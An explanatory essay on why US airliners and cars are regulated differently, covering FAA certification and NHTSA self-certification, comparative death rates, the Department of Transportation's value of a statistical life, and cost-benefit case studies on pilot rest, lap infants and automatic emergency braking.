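# Why aviation and automotive safety are regulated differently, and what this suggests for autonomous systems

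## How aircraft and cars are regulated, and how safe each is

In the United States, an airliner needs government approval before it carries passengers, but a car can go on sale without such approval. Two agencies in the Department of Transportation run these systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots, oversees airlines and runs air traffic control. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for new motor vehicles and can make manufacturers fix vehicles that turn out to be dangerous. The states license drivers.

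A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is outside the department. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country but only "significant events" on the highways and in other modes of transportation. The board determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

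### From design to a fault in service

The manufacturer of a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design, and has to show by analysis and testing that the design meets federal airworthiness standards. Under a practice called delegation, the FAA lets approved company staff make many of these findings on its behalf. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) describes the two approvals that follow. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build aircraft that match the approved design. An airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft, and nobody may lawfully fly a civil aircraft without one.

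Once the airline has the plane, the airline becomes primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy, even if it leases the aircraft or hires outside mechanics. The FAA also sets the rules for how the airline flies, maintains its fleet and trains its crews.

Now suppose that, two years in, mechanics find a crack in a wing fitting. The airline reports it, and FAA engineers and the manufacturer work out whether other aircraft of the same design could have the same problem. If there has been an accident, the NTSB investigates and may recommend a remedy. If the FAA concludes that the condition is unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the fault in every aircraft of the affected design. The manufacturer usually devises the repair, but the aircraft's operator must comply with the order. An airline that misses the deadline cannot legally fly the plane.

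New cars go through a shorter process called self-certification. NHTSA publishes standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and other features. The manufacturer designs the car, decides what testing it needs to be confident of meeting those standards, attaches a label declaring that the car complies, and ships it to dealers. A manufacturer that makes a false declaration faces legal penalties. NHTSA also buys and tests some models, but by then the public is already driving them.

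After a car is sold, its owner is responsible for maintaining it, though some states require periodic inspections. If complaints and repair claims lead the manufacturer to conclude that a part, such as one in the steering, has a safety defect, it must carry out a recall by telling NHTSA, notifying owners and remedying the fault free of charge. The same duty applies if the car breaches a federal standard. If the manufacturer will not act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. A recall places the obligation on the manufacturer, whereas an airworthiness directive places it on the company flying the aircraft. Because federal law does not require private owners to bring their cars in, a recalled car can stay on the road unrepaired for years.

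### How the two systems arose

The United States has required aircraft to be approved before flight for nearly as long as it has had an airline industry. For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, pilots needed no license and nobody inspected aircraft. According to Aleksandar Bauranov's essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026), stunt pilots fought federal licensing, while aircraft manufacturers urged Congress to adopt it. Manufacturers could not build a passenger business while the public associated flying with death, and they thought federal standards would help. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, and promoting the industry. The department issued its first aircraft certificate in March 1927, for a small open-cockpit biplane.

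The Civil Aeronautics Act replaced the 1926 law in 1938. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The public shock led to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the Federal Aviation Agency. The agency was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967, when it joined the new Department of Transportation.

Cars came under federal safety law much later than aircraft, and in very different commercial conditions. By 1966, when roughly 5 people died for every 100 million miles driven, Americans had been buying cars in huge numbers for half a century. Fear had not stopped them from buying, so carmakers had little to gain from government approval and had preferred voluntary standards. Pressure came from outside the industry, most famously from Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused manufacturers of neglecting safety.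 The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to write vehicle standards and left manufacturers to certify their own compliance. It also required manufacturers to notify buyers of safety defects, and in 1974 Congress required them to repair those defects for free.

Part of the regulatory difference goes back to who wanted the rules. Aircraft manufacturers welcomed federal approval in 1926 because they wanted to reassure passengers, but that motive may not explain why standards kept rising for the next century. Economists studied this question after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) summarizes their work as showing that market forces gave too little incentive for further safety improvements. The National Research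 Council lists continued public and congressional concern, new technology and the lessons of accident investigations among the factors that drove the standards forward.

### Deaths per mile

Crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The rate is still falling. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives estimates of 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

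Airline deaths are so few that a single accident can make up most of a year's total. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* counts 321 deaths in US civil aviation in 2024, none of them on a scheduled airline. In January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with an Army helicopter in Washington, killing 64 people aboard the airliner, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

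NHTSA's rate uses vehicle miles, but cars and planes are usually compared by passenger miles. A car carrying two people for one mile produces two passenger miles. Three sources give figures per passenger mile. Waycaster and colleagues cover 2002 to 2009, and USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* uses Department of Transportation data for 2023. The most recent is a May 2026 study by Mihhail Berezovski and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which uses data from roughly the past decade. McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk* reports the study's rate for cars.

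| Deaths per billion passenger miles | Airlines | Cars and light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 (Waycaster and colleagues) | 0.038 | 9.09 |
| 2023 (USAFacts) | 0.03 | 5.3 |
| 2016–2025 (Embry-Riddle, McDowell News) | 0.011 | 6.9 |

Flying is between 180 and 600 times safer per mile, depending on the row. The estimates differ because the rows count different deaths. The 2023 figure for aviation includes air taxis, which are small planes that account for most of the deaths in that series. The 2002–2009 figure for cars includes motorcycles and seems to include pedestrians too, because its numerator of about 41,000 deaths a year is close to the total for all road deaths in that period. Boeing helps fund the Embry-Riddle center, but the university says the company had no part in the study, and government data also show that flying is safer.

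Chance also affects how many people die in airline accidents each year. The federal table of *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* shows 380 deaths in 1996, 8 in 1997 and 1 in 1998, a drop too steep to be explained by safer flying alone. Even in a bad year, flying is far safer per mile than driving. The 64 deaths on flight 5342, spread over the 773 billion passenger miles that Americans flew in 2023, work out to about 0.08 per billion, around a sixtieth of the rate for cars.

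### Miles, trips or hours

Comparing risk per mile overstates the safety of aircraft, because the risk of a flight depends little on its length. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) examined the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006. The emergency began at cruising altitude on only one of them, and during climb or descent on the rest. The flights were also slightly shorter than normal on average. A traveler who crosses Canada with two stops therefore takes roughly three times the risk of one who flies nonstop, over almost the same distance. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, prefers to measure safety by a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight.

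The size of the safety gap depends heavily on whether risk is measured per mile, per trip or per hour. AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* reports that the study found one death per 97 million airline boardings. At 6.9 deaths per billion miles, a ten-mile drive carries a risk of about one in 14 million, so per trip the flight is only about seven times safer than the drive. The hourly gap falls in between. An airliner covers perhaps twelve times as much ground in an hour as a car, so a 600-fold advantage per mile shrinks to about 50-fold per hour.

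Which of these figures to use depends on the question. The per-mile comparison is a decent guide for someone choosing between driving and flying from Chicago to Denver, who should care about the risk of the whole journey. It is a poor guide to the risk of a single flight compared with a single drive, regardless of distance. Airlines are safer on every measure, but "hundreds of times safer" refers to the risk per mile.

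### What the road figures include

Road deaths also depend on who uses the roads and how people drive, so the death rate is a poor measure of vehicle design. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports that pedestrians and cyclists made up 21% of those who died in 2025, and motorcyclists another 16%. Drivers' choices account for many of the other deaths. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* reports that speeding was a factor in 29% of road deaths in 2024.

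Two comparisons suggest that vehicles alone don't explain road death rates. In 2020 the pandemic cut driving by 11%, yet deaths rose by 7% and the death rate per mile rose by 21%. Most cars on the road were the same as in 2019, so the change must have come largely from who was driving and how. Death rates also vary between states. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and Mississippi had 1.52. The same federal vehicle standards apply in both states, though Mississippi's cars may be older, which could explain some of the difference. Roads, speeds, seat belt use and the distance to a hospital are likely to matter too.

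Airlines control far more of what can go wrong. Professional crews fly their planes under continuous FAA oversight, along routes that air traffic controllers manage. The United States has about 240 million licensed drivers, and no regulator could supervise them that way.

The FAA certifies small aircraft as well as airliners, and it licenses recreational pilots. Yet Waycaster and colleagues put the death rate in general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying, at 30 to 160 per billion passenger miles, several times the rate for cars. The range is wide because nobody records how many passengers these planes carry. Small planes also meet less demanding design standards than airliners, and their pilots lack an airline's training and maintenance organization. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of design approval, but it gives reason to doubt that government approval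 of a design is enough to produce the airlines' safety record.

Airline passengers die far less often per mile than people in cars, and the government checks airliners far more closely than cars before anyone uses them. The Department of Transportation uses the same value of a statistical life, the sum it assigns to preventing one expected death, for every mode of transport, so these gaps don't arise because the government puts a higher price on airline passengers' lives. The explanation must lie in how regulators apply that value, what else the public demands of them, how engineers design for failure, who certifies the result, or how quickly anyone corrects a fault once it appears. How much of each gap does each of these factors explain, and how much of the remainder is due to drivers and roads?

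## What the value of a statistical life is and how the US government sets it

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. Suppose a safety rule would cut the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, it would prevent one death a year, though nobody can say whose. If each person would pay $142 a year for that reduction, the VSL is $142 times 100,000, or $14.2 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation now uses this value, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; current version effective March 2026).

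The calculation assumes that the amount people will pay rises in proportion to the reduction in risk. *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2016) gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to reduce her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and therefore $2,000 to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. The assumption fails once the payment takes up a large part of her income. At $14.2 million per life, she would have to pay $142,000 to reduce a risk by 1 in 100, which most people couldn't afford. VSL therefore suits small risks spread over many people, as most transport risks are, and is a poor guide to very large losses.

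### Other ways to put a number on a death

Cost-benefit analysis compares a proposed rule's costs with the dollar value of the harm the rule would prevent. When agencies first used it in the 1960s and 1970s, they valued each life saved at the person's expected future earnings. By that method, a worker with thirty years left at $60,000 a year is valued at $1.8 million, and a retired person with no future earnings is valued at zero. Critics thought these values were far too low, because people value their own lives and their families' lives for reasons that have little to do with pay.

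Courts use yet another measure. After a fatal crash, they typically compensate the known victim's survivors for particular losses, such as the income the victim would have brought home. VSL applies to a death that hasn't happened yet and could strike anyone in the group.

VSL also doesn't limit what a society should spend to save a known person in danger. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies that the figure has "no application to an identifiable individual", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010). Hardly anyone would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death, and rescue crews don't call off a search when its cost reaches that amount.

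### Why agencies need the figure

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). The order calls for a fuller analysis when a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and it tells agencies to adopt a rule only if the benefits "justify" the costs. To compare a $300 million cost with 40 prevented deaths, an agency needs a way to express the deaths in dollars. The Department of Transportation also analyzes the costs and benefits of its investments, under Executive Orders 12866, 12893 and 13563.

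OMB's instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB noted that most published estimates of VSL fell between $1 million and $10 million, and it left each agency to choose and defend its own. OMB replaced that version in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it reinstated in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

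The same order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from repealing old ones, unless the law prevents it. A high VSL can help a rule pass the cost-benefit test, but it doesn't help an agency find those savings.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. The Department of Transportation still publishes a value of a statistical life and expects its analysts to use it.

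### Estimating it from wages

Shops don't sell a 1-in-100,000 cut in the risk of death, so economists have to infer its price from other choices. Most of the evidence comes from jobs. If two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, the employer offering the dangerous one should have to pay more to fill it. Researchers estimate that premium with an equation like this:

ln(wage) = a + b × (risk of death) + c × (other characteristics) + error

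The other characteristics include the worker's education and experience, and features of the job such as its risk of injury. If researchers measure risk in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, b is roughly the proportional rise in pay associated with one more death per 100,000. Suppose b is 0.002 and a worker earns $71,000 a year. The extra pay for that added risk is 0.2%, or $142 a year. Together, 100,000 such workers would receive $14.2 million for accepting one more expected death among them, so the VSL is $14.2 million.

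The equation gives the right answer only if it includes everything else that affects pay. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or noisy too, and if researchers leave that out, they will count extra pay for dirt and noise as extra pay for danger.

Another problem is selection, because people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others do, or be better at avoiding it, and so may accept a smaller pay premium than a typical traveler would want. Some newer studies compare the same workers' pay before and after they change jobs, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a general taste for risk. This comparison can't show whether workers have the same preferences as children or retired passengers, who don't appear in wage data.

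The method also assumes that workers know the risks they face. If roofers believe their work is half as dangerous as it is, they will ask for about half the premium, and the VSL estimate will be about half what it should be. Researchers can also misjudge the risk, since roofers may know more about a particular site than industry averages show.

Publication bias pushes VSL estimates up. Researchers who find that dangerous jobs pay no more than safe ones may distrust the result and not publish it, so the published studies lean towards high values. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist who has produced much of this research, writes in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025) that studies using older data on deaths at work may overstate VSL by 70–80%. He considers newer studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries less prone to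 this bias. In that census, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts every death at work instead of taking a sample.

### Estimating it from purchases and surveys

Researchers have also studied what people pay for smoke detectors, bicycle helmets and safer cars. Buying a helmet shows only that the buyer thought the helmet was worth at least its price, and buyers care about style and comfort as well as safety. Cars give better evidence, because buyers can choose among safety features at a range of prices.

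Surveys that ask people what they would pay to avoid a risk avoid some of these problems. A researcher can describe the risk exactly, vary it at will, and question people who don't work. But the answers are hypothetical, and they often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a small risk should pay about $200 to avoid one twice as large. Viscusi finds severe publication bias in the survey literature and would use surveys mainly for illnesses such as cancer, where wage data are of little use.

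Agencies that weigh this evidence differently still arrive at similar numbers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) lists three of them in 2022 dollars, with $11.0 million at the EPA, $12.5 million at the Department of Transportation and $12.3 million at the Department of Health and Human Services. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because all three agencies rely heavily on wage studies, so a flaw common to those studies would affect all three numbers.

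### The Department of Transportation's method

The Department bases its current value on a review it carried out for its 2013 *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013). A panel of five economists unanimously advised the Department to rely only on wage studies from the previous ten years that used the complete count of workplace deaths. The Department found fifteen studies that used this count and kept nine. Their estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with an average of $9.14 million, which the Department rounded to $9.1 million.

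The choice of studies affected the figure. The Department dropped two studies because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, seemed implausibly high, and another because it measured risk by occupation alone. Including all three would have raised the average by more than a third, to about $12.4 million. Viscusi sat on the panel and wrote or co-wrote six of the nine studies that the Department kept. Those six average $8.6 million and the other three $10.2 million, so there is no sign that his role raised the figure, but the evidence base is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

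Since 2013 the Department has updated the value with a formula:

VSL now = VSL in base year × (prices now ÷ prices then) × (real income now ÷ real income then)^ε

The Department measures prices with the Consumer Price Index and real income with the median weekly earnings of full-time workers, adjusted for inflation. The exponent ε is the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. The Department sets ε at 1.0, so VSL grows at the same rate as median earnings before adjusting for inflation. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%, so the calculation is $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million.

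Economists disagree about that elasticity. The Department used 0.55 until 2013, when it switched to 1.0. Newer studies had put the elasticity between about 1.3 and 1.6, but the Department chose 1.0 as a compromise, partly because those studies compared richer and poorer workers at one time, and the same relationship may not hold as a whole country gets richer. Viscusi now thinks a figure below 1.0 may have better support in the United States. The choice hardly matters for updates over a few years. An elasticity of 0.55 would have given $9.5 million for 2015 instead of $9.6 million.

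The Department values injuries as fractions of VSL. Studies of what people would pay to avoid injuries don't cover the full range of severity, so researchers rated how much each kind of injury reduces the quality of a person's remaining life. Analysts classify each injured person by their worst injury and multiply VSL by the corresponding fraction.

| Worst injury | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
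|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

Analysts also have to repeat their calculations with a low and a high VSL. The 2013 guidance set these at $5.2 million and $12.9 million, and the update formula would raise them to roughly $8 million and $20 million today. The Department doesn't treat its central figure of $14.2 million as a strict cutoff, so a rule that costs somewhat more than that per death prevented may still be worth adopting.

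### From $2.5 million to $14.2 million

The Department first set a value for all its agencies in January 1993, at $2.5 million, and had raised it only to $3.0 million by 2002. In February 2008 it nearly doubled the figure to $5.8 million. Gribbin (2008) wrote in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* that the old value was "seriously out of date" compared with recent research and the values that other agencies used. The change took effect immediately and raised the benefit of preventing 100 deaths from $300 million to $580 million.

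The 2013 review made the next large increase, to $9.1 million. Since then the value has risen only through the formula, by 56% between base years 2012 and 2025, mostly because of inflation. Putnam and Coes (2021), in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, told analysts to apply the formula themselves, though the Department still publishes the result.

The two biggest jumps thus came from economists reading the evidence differently, and don't show that Americans suddenly cared more about safety. Both applied to the FAA and NHTSA alike, because the Department uses a single value whatever "the mode of travel, or the nature of the risk". It also doesn't adjust the value for the age or income of the people a rule protects. A higher VSL therefore strengthens the case for new airliner and car standards in the same proportion.

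### One value for everyone

Many economists would expect VSL to differ between people, because richer people will pay more for the same cut in risk. The Department's own income elasticity of 1.0 implies this too. At that elasticity, the average VSL is 1.9 times the value supported by the willingness to pay of workers at the tenth percentile of income, according to work by Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi that Viscusi summarizes. Basing the VSL for those workers on their own willingness to pay would lower it from $14.2 million to about $7.5 million.

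Viscusi nevertheless favors a single value, arguing that government should treat all lives equally. A single value also redistributes toward poorer people, who get more protection than they would have bought for themselves. They clearly benefit when somebody else pays. But when a safety rule raises the price of a car, the buyer pays, and a poor one might have preferred to keep the money. The case for a single value is therefore stronger for safety that taxpayers fund than for safety that people have to buy.

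If airline passengers are richer on average than people on the road, an income-based VSL might well be higher for aviation. If they earned twice as much, an elasticity of 1.0 would double their VSL, which would justify somewhat stricter rules. That difference would be small compared with the gap in death rates, which are at least 180 times lower per mile for airlines, although death rates need not change in proportion to VSL. Even if the Department stopped using a single value, differences in VSL would probably explain little of the gap.

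Age has caused more political trouble than income. In 2003, when the EPA analyzed an air pollution plan, it tested the effect of valuing older people's lives at 37% less than younger people's. The lower value cut the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year. Critics called it a "senior death discount". The EPA dropped the adjustment, and Congress barred agencies from spending money on analyses that used such a discount.

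The argument for a lower VSL for older people is that a rule that saves a 75-year-old preserves fewer years of life than one that saves a 30-year-old. Some analysts therefore prefer to value each year of life. But Viscusi finds that VSL rises until middle age and then declines. A fixed value per year would misstate what people are willing to pay for safety, because that doesn't depend only on how many years they have left.

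In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value preventing a child's death at $26 million, twice its figure for an adult. It relied on five survey-based articles in which respondents valued children's safety at between 1.2 and 2.9 times that of adults. Kniesner and Viscusi, writing for the Cato Institute, had already accused the Commission of changing the rules to make a standard for window-blind cords look worthwhile. The cords killed about nine people a year. If all were children, doubling the value would raise the annual benefit of preventing those deaths from $117 million to $234 million.

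The Commission withdrew the policy on February 24, 2026 and went back to a single value for children and adults. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) called the evidence too weak, because the articles drew on only four surveys, some of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and the questions concerned illnesses rather than accidents with products. The policy also implied that the value of a person's life halves at age 18. The Commission also worried that courts would strike down rules that depended on the higher value for children.

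These are good reasons not to double the value, but they don't show that the adult figure is right for children. Wage studies contain no children, so applying the adult figure to them is a convention. The Department of Transportation keeps the value the same but tells analysts to point out to decision-makers when a rule particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly.

### Whether some deaths should count for more

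Many people fear plane crashes more than car crashes, and passengers can do nothing to prevent a plane crash. If VSL is supposed to reflect what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, perhaps it should be higher for deaths that people dread or can't control. Someone who would pay twice as much to avoid dying in a plane crash as in a car crash has a preference like any other, and a single value doesn't reflect it.

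The evidence for such a premium in transport is weak. OMB's 2003 circular cites an EPA science advisory board, which found that the research didn't support adjusting VSL for most features of a risk. But Viscusi and colleagues found that people would pay 20% more to avoid death from bladder cancer than death in an accident, and still more to avoid death from blood cancer. That premium probably reflects the months of illness before death, which neither plane crashes nor car crashes involve. Viscusi and Elissa Gentry also compared workplace deaths in transport with other workplace deaths and found that the usual wage-based values applied to both. Since most workplace transport deaths happen on the road, this supports using the figure for cars but provides little evidence about the dread of flying.

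Control doesn't separate planes from cars very neatly either. Airline passengers choose to fly, while a pedestrian hit by a speeding driver didn't choose that risk. Pedestrians and cyclists make up about a fifth of road deaths, so a premium for involuntary risk would also raise the value placed on preventing many road deaths.

Fear can also come from misjudging the odds. If travelers would pay extra for safety because they think flying is more dangerous than it is, adding a premium for airline deaths would make the government spend money on a risk that is mostly imaginary. Doubling the value for airline deaths would justify spending $28 million to prevent one, while a road improvement that saves a life for $15 million would still be rejected. The Department avoids this by not adding a premium for dread, but members of Congress and the officials who write the rules can still respond to public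 fear.

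## How the same value leads to different rules for airlines and cars

The Department of Transportation sets the VSL, but the rest of a cost-benefit analysis varies from rule to rule. The number of deaths prevented depends on how often an accident happens, how many people it kills and how well the remedy works. The cost depends on how many vehicles or workers the rule covers. Even with a single VSL, the FAA can reject a rule for one group of pilots that it accepts for another, and NHTSA can find that a rule's benefits are about twenty times its cost and still move to postpone it.

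### Rest for cargo pilots

In 2010 Congress told the FAA to write new limits on pilots' hours to reduce fatigue. The FAA first proposed limits for all large passenger and cargo airlines, but its final rule, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), covers only passenger flights. The rule gives pilots a ten-hour break before each duty period, with time for at least eight hours' sleep, and 30 consecutive hours off each week, up from 24. Cargo airlines may choose to follow the same limits.

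The FAA left cargo crews out because of the cost, which it first estimated at $306 million, compared with benefits of $20–33 million. A pilots' union, the Independent Pilots Association, challenged the decision in court. While preparing its defense, the FAA found errors in its cost figures and ordered a new analysis. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) gives the results in 2011 dollars for 2012–2023.

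| | Cost | Benefit, base case | Benefit, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger flights | $462 million | $401 million | $757 million |
| Cargo flights | $452 million | $3 million | $10 million |

The costs are nearly the same, but a cargo plane carries only a few people. The FAA also found just one past cargo accident that the rule might have prevented. It cut the rule's estimated effectiveness against that accident from 75% to 15% after the cargo airlines pointed out that the crew's schedule would have been legal under the new limits.

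No plausible VSL would have changed the result for cargo. At $9.1 million, the value the Department adopted in 2013, the rule would have had to prevent about 50 deaths to cover its cost, or more than a dozen fatal crashes with four people aboard each. Even if every dollar of benefit came from lives saved, the VSL would have had to be at least 45 times as high.

The costs and benefits of the passenger rule were much closer. Costs exceeded benefits in the base case, but the FAA adopted the rule anyway, citing the high case and benefits it couldn't express in dollars. The agency added that saving 85 lives in ten years would justify the rule, and a single airliner can carry more people than that. When costs and benefits are this close, pressure from Congress or the public can easily decide the outcome.

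Three pilots' unions objected that the FAA had no right to consider costs. The 2010 law required it to use "the best available scientific information" and listed twelve things to consider, such as the time of day, the time zones crossed and research on sleep, but cost wasn't among them. The unions relied on *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA couldn't consider costs under a part of the Clean Air Act that didn't mention them.

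The FAA replied that the list has a thirteenth item, which covers any other matter the agency's head considers appropriate. Presidents have required agencies to weigh costs since 1981, so the FAA considered cost an appropriate matter. It also cited *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), in which the Court decided that a law that didn't mention costs left the agency to choose whether to consider them. The Clean Air Act mentions costs in some places, so their omission from another was meaningful, but the 2010 law doesn't mention cost-benefit analysis anywhere.

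The FAA's reading of the law is reasonable, but the unions were right that the science gives no reason to treat cargo and passenger pilots differently. The 2012 rule calls the causes of fatigue "universal" and cites this as a reason to apply the same limits to every kind of passenger airline. A cargo pilot landing at 4 a.m. is presumably as tired as a passenger pilot landing at the same hour. Both pilots' lives count equally in the calculation, but the cargo pilot gets less protection because fewer other people are on board.

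### Infants on laps

US airlines let a child under two fly on an adult's lap, usually without a ticket, although everyone else must have a seat and belt. The NTSB has long urged the FAA to require a restraint for every infant. The FAA agrees that infants are safer in restraints but won't require them, because it thinks more people would die as a result.

The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) identifies three infants whom a restraint would have saved in almost 32 years of airline accidents. They died in crashes at Denver in 1987, Sioux City in 1989 and Charlotte in 1994. The NTSB agrees with that count. Because fatal accidents have become much rarer since those crashes, the FAA assumes that requiring restraints for infants would save at most one infant every 10 to 15 years.

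But parents would have to buy another ticket. A family flying with a lap infant has 2.2 paying passengers on average, so one more ticket raises the cost of the trip by about 45%. Some families would drive instead. The FAA expected about 80 million of these family trips by air over ten years, and it assumed that a smaller share of families would switch to driving on longer trips.

| Trip length (miles) | Share of all travelers who already drive | Assumed share of flying families who switch | Trips diverted (millions) | Vehicle miles added (billions) |
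|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 95% | 33.3% | 5.83 | 2.02 |
| 500–749 | 62% | 22% | 2.58 | 1.60 |
| 750–999 | 44% | 15% | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| 1,000–1,499 | 31% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 11.33 | 6.39 |

To estimate how many people would die on those journeys, the FAA started with a rate of 11.4 deaths per billion vehicle miles on interstate highways. It doubled the rate because these families average 3.2 people per car instead of the usual 1.6, then lowered it slightly because back seats are safer. It nearly halved the result because parents with children in the car drink and speed less than other drivers. It then added a small amount for pedestrians and cyclists, which brought the rate to 11.3. Multiplying 6.39 billion miles by 11.3 deaths per billion gives 72 deaths in ten years, compared with one infant saved. The comparison doesn't require a VSL because both sides are measured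 in deaths.

The diversion rates are the weakest part of the calculation, and the NTSB has disputed that so many families would drive instead. The FAA had no direct measurement of how many would. It argued that a third was a cautious guess for short trips because 95% of travelers already drive that far. But families who still fly 350 miles when nearly everyone else drives may have strong reasons, such as an urgent trip or no car, and might pay an extra fare rather than drive. The FAA also cited research suggesting that a 10% rise in fares on short routes cuts demand by about 17%. That drop can include people who change airlines or stay home, so it doesn't show how many would drive.

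However, the FAA's conclusion would hold at much lower rates than these. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, there is one death for about every 88 million miles of driving, or roughly 157,000 diverted trips of average length. If more than one in 500 of these families drove instead of flying, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. Even if preventable infant deaths returned to their 1987–1994 rate of about four per decade, the rule would do net harm if more than about 1 family in 135 switched. The FAA says its conclusion would hold even if its estimates were five times too high, which would leave about 14 deaths.

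Airlines could reduce the effect by selling infant seats at a discount. At half price, the cost of a trip would rise by about 23%, and if the number of families switching to driving fell in proportion, 36 people would die instead of 72. Even if no family switched, the rule would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. At only $100 a seat, 80 million seats would cost $8 billion to save one infant, more than 500 times the current value of a statistical life (VSL).

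The FAA rejected a stricter rule for airlines because flying is already so much safer than driving. The same argument applies in principle to any airline rule that raises fares, but most such rules spread their costs thinly over all passengers, while the rejected rule would have put the whole cost on a few families.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require it in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires it from September 2029. In tests, vehicles will have to avoid hitting a car ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

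NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million in 2020 dollars. That is around $23 per vehicle, according to *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. With injuries counted as fractions of a death, the benefit is 517 to 638 "equivalent lives" a year. The figure depends on how heavily NHTSA discounts future benefits, since a car sold today will prevent crashes over many years.

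Dividing $354 million by those figures gives a cost of $550,000 to $680,000 per equivalent life. The VSL in the same dollars was $11.6 million, so the rule would have passed even if the Department had valued lives at a fifteenth of that. The benefits of the pilot rest rule for passenger flights were between 0.9 and 1.6 times its cost.

NHTSA was slow to require automatic braking, despite its good return. Research on the technology began in the 1990s, and for years the agency relied on safety ratings and promises from manufacturers. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit it to nearly all their vehicles. They have now met the last target, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. But to meet the pledge, a system only has to slow the car by 10 miles per hour in one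 of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour. NHTSA wanted a stricter standard because most deaths occur in crashes at higher speeds.

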